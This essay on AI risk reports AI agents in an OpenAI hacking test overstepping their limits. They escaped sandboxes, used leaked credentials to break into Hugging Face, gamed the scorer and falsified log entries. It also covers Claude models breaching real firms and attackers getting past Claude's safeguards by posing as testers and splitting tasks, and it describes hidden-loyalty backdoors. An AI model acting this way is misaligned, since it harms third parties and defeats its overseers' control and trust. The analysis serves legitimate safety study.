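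In computer security, defenders have the advantage of knowing their own systems better than outsiders do, and they can search them for flaws before anyone attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, but they became an important part of defence. When the internet arrived, however, computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

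Attackers, however, don't have to wait for an organisation to approve a budget, train its staff and replace old equipment. Suppose AI finds a flaw in software that 100,000 organisations use, and the software's maker releases a fix the next day. If 95% of them install it within a week, 5,000 are still vulnerable, and an attacker running enough copies of the AI could try to break into all of them. A well-staffed technology company may therefore keep up with AI attackers while a small hospital falls behind. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk, and want public investment in their defences, but they don't measure how far behind those organisations are.

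Developers could give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model before everyone else. But Narayanan and Kapoor think openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. A few months may be enough to fix the most important software, but not to replace the control equipment in a country's power stations.

Defence against biological attacks depends much more on prevention. An attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skills as well as information, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biological material and closer tracking of dangerous substances. These measures could work whether or not the attacker used AI. Once a disease is spreading, AI gives defenders less help. It might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it to billions.

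## What have AI agents done outside their permitted limits so far?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Tests on simulated networks can show whether agents are able to break in. This case also gives evidence about whether they will do so without permission, whether copies will help one another, and whether people will notice in time.

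### A test that some agents couldn't pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each one had to attack a piece of software through a particular known flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, any other approach would count as a failure. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments meant to keep them away from the internet and from each other. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure how much hacking the models could do without them.

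Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

These agents rarely gave up on impossible assignments, whereas an employee would usually tell the boss or stop trying. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox.

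### From a request for help to a break-in

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note in a shared software store asking for ideas. The agents had permission to use the store for installing programs. Other agents found the note and began to reply. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

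Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scorer would check how they had got the flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this. Hundreds of agents made the same mistake and spent days trying to fool the check they expected, which led to the attack.

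The agents organised themselves quite elaborately. One agent with a large computing budget left took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and began assigning jobs. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent tried an experiment that others had urged on it, and its run ended straight afterwards.

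The agents cooperated much more than models did in most of the laboratory games, partly because their goals were compatible, since a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. But they also duplicated work, quarrelled over shared equipment and made confident predictions that turned out wrong. METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped, but it thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long time to work.

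The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. The next day, agents found ways into the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of computers.

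### What were the agents trying to achieve?

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 were interested in both. METR didn't check these classifications in detail, and it says the two motives were often difficult to separate.

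On either account, the agents' goal of getting a pass mark came from the assignment. None of the motives METR lists involves hurting Hugging Face or anyone else. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

The case is relevant to the instrumental convergence thesis because the agents had a harmless goal and sought resources and access just to pass a test. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broad interest in obtaining credentials or shared computing infrastructure. They expected that more access would probably be useful, much as a person would, and this was enough to lead them to enter another company's computers.

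The agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", and not Hugging Face's systems. A few held back. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but decided the ethical risk was too great, though it kept using login credentials it had no right to use. The agents also dropped a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset after one of them asked the rest for their consent. Training had given the models some scruples, but these usually didn't stop them.

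Many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries, all of which seemed to be small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. They did not similarly try to disguise their written reasoning, so investigators could learn a lot from it.

The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about what happened. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens and someone could read 240,000 in a working day, one person would need more than 40 years to read them all.

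The team therefore relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR couldn't rule out that its agents had misled it. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The two organisations agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed earlier, and OpenAI requested the other. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

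### People noticed, but didn't stop it

The checkpoints argument is reassuring only if people intervene when they get the chance. OpenAI had at least three chances before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
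| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded the software store and taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and restarted tests on 7 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. They are easier to recognize in hindsight, because a security team may see many odd events that lead to nothing. But no one had to outwit a superior intelligence to catch them. The information existed, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the importance of the agents' communications. The agents had a new message board within about a day of the restart.

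Hugging Face detected the intruders itself, with the help of AI that sorts through security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, but Hugging Face didn't know whose it was. The company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then had to use GLM-5.2, an openly available model. Safeguards against misuse can therefore slow down the defence if nobody has arranged exceptions beforehand.

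OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack after receiving an alert on 19 July about unusual activity on its internal systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, a week after the attack, and learned that it had already done so.

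### The damage, and what OpenAI changed

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also misused customer accounts on two other services. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents tampered with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists.

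This was a serious security breach, but it was far less harmful than a month-long power cut or an attack that kills hundreds of people, partly because the agents weren't trying to cause damage. Many organisations download models from Hugging Face, so an intruder with the same access and worse intentions might have harmed a lot of them. Luck also limited the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day.

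OpenAI's own systems were in some ways worse affected. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. They then took control of a group of OpenAI's computers. The earlier agents' work remained usable after they had stopped, without any agent having to avoid being switched off.

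OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its files. It removed the software store from its test environment, reduced the tests' routes to the internet, and extended automated monitoring of what agents write in their reasoning. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though OpenAI had already studied the incident closely when it made this judgement. The monitoring also depends on agents continuing to write down their plans openly.

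OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran them with the instructions and software that its ordinary customers get. This encouraging result suggests that fairly simple measures have a large effect. However, it is early and comes from OpenAI's own tests, and a company that ran 100 times as many agents could still have about as many break-ins.

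### Other agents that broke the rules

OpenAI's first disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. Anthropic had meant the tests to run in isolated, fictional environments, but a setup error let the models reach the internet. The models were following an instruction to attack a target, and people had failed to make sure that the target was fictional.

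Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models involved each responded differently to evidence that the targets were real. Since the models had similar tasks, this suggests that training can make a large difference to whether an agent stops.

Such cases were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, counts six affected runs among them, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs a day would produce about 43 break-ins. Ordinary office tasks would presumably lead to break-ins far less often than hacking tests do, but there would also be many more of these tasks.

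AISI recorded a much higher rate of rule-breaking in tests that gave agents access to the live internet, where it found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because an unsanctioned action can be much less serious than a break-in. But they do suggest that how often agents misbehave depends heavily on the task, the model and the setup, so a single overall rate wouldn't mean much.

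### A training fault or a warning?

Sceptics think these incidents are evidence of badly designed training and tests, but only weak evidence of a coming conflict between people and AI. The Breakthrough Journal essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes this view and attributes such cheating to training that rewarded it.

OpenAI's findings support this explanation. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during training. The models also learned to leave messages for each other in places where they weren't supposed to. By July they were doing the same things that had earned them rewards before, but on a larger scale.

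OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that needed several unusual conditions at once, including impossible tasks and very persistent models. The test was also about hacking, which made breaking into systems an obvious approach. An agent that handles invoices would have less reason to try it.

One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, instead calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it may be the last one. This worry has some basis. People found out what happened because the agents wrote their plans in fairly plain English and left tens of thousands of messages. Later agents that concealed their reasoning might do more harm before anyone understood what they were doing.

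The two views are partly compatible. A company whose servers the agents enter has the same problem whether or not faulty training is to blame. The sceptics' explanation also describes one way that misaligned goals arise, and the argument about power-seeking depends on such goals arising. The sceptics have the better case about the agents' aim, which was to pass a test. Nothing suggests that the agents would have tried to take control of anything that didn't seem useful for passing it.

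The scale of the Hugging Face attack seems unusual, but it doesn't seem unusual for agents to go outside their permitted limits to finish a task. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had already used other people's exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face. Similar incidents happened at a second company, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI developers. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, which is fair if those two are considered alone.

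The disagreement should get easier to settle. If this behaviour largely disappears once developers stop rewarding it, even as models become more capable, the sceptics will have been right to treat it as an engineering fault. The more worried view would gain support if the behaviour keeps returning in new forms or becomes harder to see.

### Would human-level agents have managed it?

None of the agents was superintelligent. They misjudged how OpenAI would score them, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the days that METR studied. But they were much better at hacking than an ordinary skilled worker, and they discovered several previously unknown flaws in software that professionals had written and maintained. The attack is therefore imperfect evidence about human-level AI.

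Large numbers of agents can make up for some lack of skill. If an attack needs one difficult discovery and each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of making it, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. For agents with a tenth of that ability, the chance is 11%. But if the attack needs three such discoveries, the stronger group makes all three about 34% of the time and the weaker group only about 0.1% of the time, so a tenfold difference in skill leads to a more than 200-fold difference in the chance of success. The real chances are unknown, and copies don't fail independently, but the example shows why many ordinary agents might achieve little against a well-defended target.

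Much of the attack didn't need expert skill, however. An ordinary office worker could leave a note, divide up tasks or try a password that somebody had left on the internet. Once one agent had found a way in, others could repeat it using the instructions on the message board. A population of human-level agents might therefore need only one expert, or a published description of a flaw. They could also choose easier victims, since many organisations take weeks to fix publicly known flaws.

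The incident gives good reason to think that agents that are numerous, persistent and share with one another can be more dangerous than a test of any single agent would suggest. It is weaker evidence that merely human-level agents could break into a competent technology company. It is even weaker evidence that they could cause a global catastrophe, because the agents in this incident acted only on computers and failed to stay hidden. Hugging Face noticed them and shut them out within about three days of their first use of its credentials. A group trying to gain lasting power over people would have to avoid discovery for much longer, and would face defenders who knew what to look for.

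## How much more harm can people do with a human-level assistant?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. But a person who wants to do harm can order an AI to do it, and a system that reliably does what its user asks would help them.

Many crimes take skilled work, and criminals struggle to hire people who can do it. A gang that wants to break into companies' networks has to find weaknesses, write software and make sense of whatever it steals. Most people who can do these things have legal jobs that pay well, and anyone the gang approaches might go to the police. An AI system no better than an ordinary specialist could therefore lead to much more crime by doing this work cheaply.

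Cheaper work also makes more targets worth attacking, including small organisations that were previously not worth the trouble. Suppose a break-in takes $20,000 of skilled work and has a 10% chance of earning a gang $50,000. The average return is $5,000, so the gang wouldn't bother. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack makes an average profit of $4,000, even though it is no more likely to succeed.

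Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can achieve with AI help than with other resources. AI can raise the skill of novices, so that more people can attempt an attack, or multiply the output of experts, so that each can attempt more. Suppose 100 malicious experts each have a 10% chance of carrying out an attack this year, and 10,000 malicious novices each have a 0.01% chance. On average, the experts carry out ten attacks and the novices one. Doubling the experts' output would add ten attacks, but AI would have to make each novice 11 times as likely to carry out an attack to add the same number.

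### A spying campaign that AI mostly carried out

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of AI multiplying experts' work. In September 2025 the company found that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it says is sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

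Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. To get past Claude's training, they claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. Their tools were mostly free programs that security testers already use, so the campaign depended much more on doing a lot of routine work than on technical brilliance.

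In one example from the campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator worked for two to ten minutes. At that rate, one operator could in principle oversee 24 to 30 jobs at once. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. If checking the results of a four-hour job took the operator another half hour, they could oversee only six jobs at once.

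Outsiders can't easily check this account, because Anthropic named no victims and didn't publish the technical traces that other security firms use to recognise an attacker. It inferred Claude's share of the work partly from how quickly the requests arrived. It also sells Claude to defenders and recommends AI for defence in the same document. None of this makes the account wrong, and the case is good evidence that AI saved the group labour. It is weaker evidence that AI let the group do anything new, because a well-funded state group might have broken into a handful of organisations without it.

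### Criminals, students and a lone activist

People with far fewer resources were soon working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, news outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist worked alone, using other people's AI accounts, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. They took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, some including people's political opinions. They then built a hidden website where visitors could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

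Anthropic also found several criminals whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A separate group of Chinese speakers, including two undergraduates, had agents search security products for flaws around the clock. One of the group's projects turned up more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

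None of the attacks relied on an entirely new technique, and people still chose the targets and decided how to make money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Greater AI autonomy let attackers hit more victims at lower cost, but didn't necessarily make each attack worse.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture, covering 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to prepare attacks, usually by writing malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher by Anthropic rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

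An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. This fits the idea that AI makes an attacker's own skill matter less. But the score measures how worrying a case looks, not how much damage the attacker did or how much they could have done without AI.

The details of an attack on several South Korean banks are less dramatic than the newsletter Big Technology suggests when it cites the attack among recent hacks as a sign of a coming catastrophe. According to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), Shinhan Bank lost personal data on about 25,000 customers and Kookmin Bank on 119. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, suspects a 26-year-old in southern China, partly because someone using the attacker's AI tools had asked for help with a CV. A man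 who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the break-ins happened between late September and early October.

The attacker seems to have found stealing the data easier than profiting from it. CrowdStrike thinks money was the motive, but the attacker asked Claude where people usually sell stolen Korean data. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) cites a report that the attacker had no specific plan for making money. Big Technology also mentions a group that attacked more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, but doesn't explain how much AI contributed.

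### An experiment with laboratory novices

These hacking cases have no comparison group, so we can't tell how the same attackers would have done without AI. Biology has better evidence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

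Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure.

A difference of one person could easily be chance, but the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference. With so few successes, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter to AI raising it 2.6 times. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with completion rates this low would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

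The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a group of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it should carry less weight than the main result.

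Other results also suggested that AI helped modestly. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people with AI were more likely than the others to get that far. Written instructions seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. But the models often made mistakes when recommending DNA fragments and chemicals, and novices may not have known enough to spot them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching.

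The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a single project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models were from mid-2025. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer be sure of this for its current ones. Trials like this will probably always lag behind the technology. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026.

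### Experts who need more hands

The trial's results don't apply to trained scientists, who already have the laboratory, materials and manual skills that the novices lacked. Big Technology mentions a scientist who used Claude to plan research that might have made bird flu more transmissible. But Anthropic says the research was at a very early stage and that the company's filters kept the scientist from using its more capable models for it. Anthropic judged that the older models had mostly given clerical help.

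In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's filters allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone make one more dangerous. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Expert uplift is hard to limit because the same request could come from someone developing a vaccine or a weapon.

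If planning and writing take up a third of a scientist's working time and AI does all of it, the scientist can run 1.5 times as many experiments. The gain is limited because the cells and animals in those experiments won't grow any faster.

A group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen ran into a similar limit. Anthropic reports that they used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance systems for rockets and missiles. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and another checking the code. They test-fired a guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. Claude had apparently made up for a shortage of software engineers, but the group still had to build and test the rocket.

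### A debater who types faster

Fraud and propaganda need less equipment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in online text chats. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed participants' ratings, compared with a chat about something else, and how much more AI changed them.

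| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

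The AI's advantage over even the best debaters seems to have come from speed and volume, not from arguments beyond human ability. It sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it performed no better than the coached debaters, so at human speed it was a very good human-level persuader.

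Some of the other results suggest that AI could help fraudsters. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were inaccurate. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, while AI raised it by about 21p.

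When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A fraudster needs to persuade someone only once, so this fading hardly matters to them, but it matters a lot to anyone who hopes to control what a population believes.

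The participants had also agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them. Real propagandists have to get people's attention first, and AI helps less with that. Anthropic found a French advertising agency that had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake accounts that posted comments. Few real people seem to have engaged with it, although Anthropic shut the operation down early. The propaganda that reached the most people went out through state media, which already had an audience.

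### How quickly do these abilities spread?

Anthropic can ban an account, but a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately and train away its safeguards. The attacker in South Korea already depended on such models. Bot Mutiny reports that the main one was DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also ran GLM-5.3, another openly available Chinese model, and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, so the use of Claude Code doesn't show that Claude did the work.

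Even if open models are only months behind the best closed ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, the gap in ability can be large. If time horizons keep doubling every 4.2 months for both kinds of model, an open model six months behind can manage tasks a little over a third as long as the leading model can, and one a year behind can manage tasks about a seventh as long.

A delay like this gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't prevent a harm that needs only a fixed level of ability. Open models will probably be able to do an ordinary specialist's work soon after closed models can, however much closed models have improved by then.

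Attack methods also spread quickly. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign in September 2025, and the lone activist was using a similar approach by spring 2026. Anyone can now download software that coordinates AI agents in an attack, so a newcomer doesn't have to build it.

Closed models also reach people whom their developers try to exclude. Criminals steal customers' access keys or buy them from resellers. When Claude would refuse a request, one reseller's platform for biologists automatically sent it to a more permissive competitor. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform, but the operator was back within days. Still, restrictions seem to have made some difference. In the cases Anthropic described in 2026, it found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities.

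Companies can sometimes control how people use open models. The attacker in South Korea probably used DeepSeek's model through a reseller instead of running it privately. Companies that host open models could watch for customers like this and refuse to serve them.

### When skill isn't what stops an attacker

This route to harm requires only a person with bad intentions and a competent AI system. Someone who rejects every argument about AI seeking power or an intelligence explosion can still accept that this kind of harm is possible.

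Sceptics can reply that would-be attackers are often held back by something other than a lack of skill, such as fear of prison, no access to materials or no way to profit. How much AI increases attacks then depends on how scarce the skill already is. If only 10% of the people who want to carry out a certain attack have the skill for it, giving it to all of them makes attacks up to ten times as common. If 80% already have it, attacks can increase by at most a quarter.

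The reply is more convincing for biology and propaganda than for hacking. A would-be bioterrorist still needs a laboratory, and a propagandist still needs an audience. A hacker can reach most victims from an ordinary computer, so more of the difficulty is probably in the skilled work. Cheap labour can also ease other constraints. For example, someone who uses AI instead of accomplices avoids the risk that one will go to the police, though the AI's developer may notice what they are doing.

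Skill may matter for the worst attacks because so few people have both the skill and the motive. Suppose one working-age adult in a million wants to cause mass death, and one in 10,000 has the skill to do it. If the two are unrelated, about 5,000 of the world's 5 billion working-age adults have the motive, but on average only 0.5 have both. If AI multiplied the number of people with the skill by 1.4, the uplift Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, that average would rise to 0.7. If AI instead gave the skill to one person in 100, it would rise to 50. Those 50 people would still need materials and a laboratory, so checks on who can buy them would matter even more than they do now.

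## Could human-level AI workers take power away from most people?

Presidents, generals and company directors need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, strike, leak documents or vote for someone else. When Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

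AI workers could remove the check that human employees place on their leaders, even without being smarter than the people they replace. Suppose a tax office replaces 10,000 clerks with AI systems that do the job exactly as well. Taxpayers might notice no difference, but a minister who wanted to use the tax system to harass opponents would no longer need thousands of people to cooperate, or have to worry that one of them would tell a newspaper.

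People could lose power quickly if a small group deliberately used AI workers to replace everyone who might stop it. They could also lose power over decades without anyone planning it.

### A coup with fewer accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help one person or a small group seize control of a country. Leaders could replace their staff with AI workers loyal only to them. Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people rely on. Finally, a few officials or executives could have exclusive access to the most capable AI.

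Of the ways AI workers could concentrate power, giving a leader a loyal workforce requires the least capable AI. A system that can do an intelligence analyst's job can also do it for a would-be dictator. The leader would still need some human help, but could buy it more easily. Suppose a coup needs 5,000 people to cooperate, and its leader has $50 million to spend on their loyalty, or $10,000 each. If AI takes over nine tenths of the jobs, the leader can offer the remaining 500 people $100,000 each, and far fewer people can expose the plot.

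But people would still have to guard buildings, arrest opponents and repair drones. A leader would also have to install the AI workforce while the existing staff could still object. And developers could train these systems to refuse illegal orders instead of making them loyal to one person. Much of the risk therefore depends on whether legislatures decide whom government AI should obey before it replaces many people.

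A system with a hidden loyalty would behave normally in tests and serve its secret master later. This takes some deception, but no more than a human spy manages. One successful act of tampering affects every copy of the model, whereas a spymaster has to recruit people one at a time. Ordinary testing could easily miss the loyalty. If the trigger were a phrase of six words, each from a list of 2,000, there would be 6.4 × 10¹⁹ possible phrases, and trying a million of them every second would take about 2 million years. Inspectors could do better than guessing by examining the training data or the inside of the model. Hiding the loyalty from them might require an expert, but a system without that expertise might still be able to act on it later.

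Exclusive access is the route that depends most on AI being above human level. Davidson and colleagues focus on superhuman ability in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, which nobody else could match. Exclusive access to a million human-level AI workers would be less of an advantage, because some governments and companies already employ that many people. It could still be dangerous in hacking, where extra workers help a lot, or if the rest of the government did not know what the million were doing.

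A human plot to seize power could also end up putting misaligned AI in charge, and most people would lose their say whether the plotters or the AI held power. A commenter discussing *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time, so the AI systems might keep the power for themselves. The commenter adds that if the systems did hand it over, that would suggest alignment was working.

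### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The paper argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company. These systems also depend on people's work and thinking, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. If AI did the work, that pressure would weaken, and people might then lose the money and bargaining power they use to steer these systems.

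This danger differs from the one in the standard argument about superintelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this view overlooks accumulative risk, in which smaller harms from AI build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually discuss such harms as ethical or social problems, not as threats to humanity's survival.

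*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which repeated disruptions make society less resilient until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't need a final event, because they count the permanent loss of influence as a catastrophe in itself, whether or not it could also lead to extinction. Neither version requires an AI system that can outwit humanity. But both are hard to test in advance, because nobody knows where the threshold is and societies absorb many separate harms without collapsing.

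*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both assume that technology will keep advancing without interruption. This is reasonable to doubt, because a country in serious trouble might stop building data centres or lose its supply of chips. The objection is weaker if AI only has to reach human level, since companies could keep replacing people with existing systems even if progress then stopped.

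### Who would the economy serve?

Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that workers' pay has amounted to about 60% of it for more than a century. Most people have money to spend because employers need their work, and that spending gives companies a reason to make what people want.

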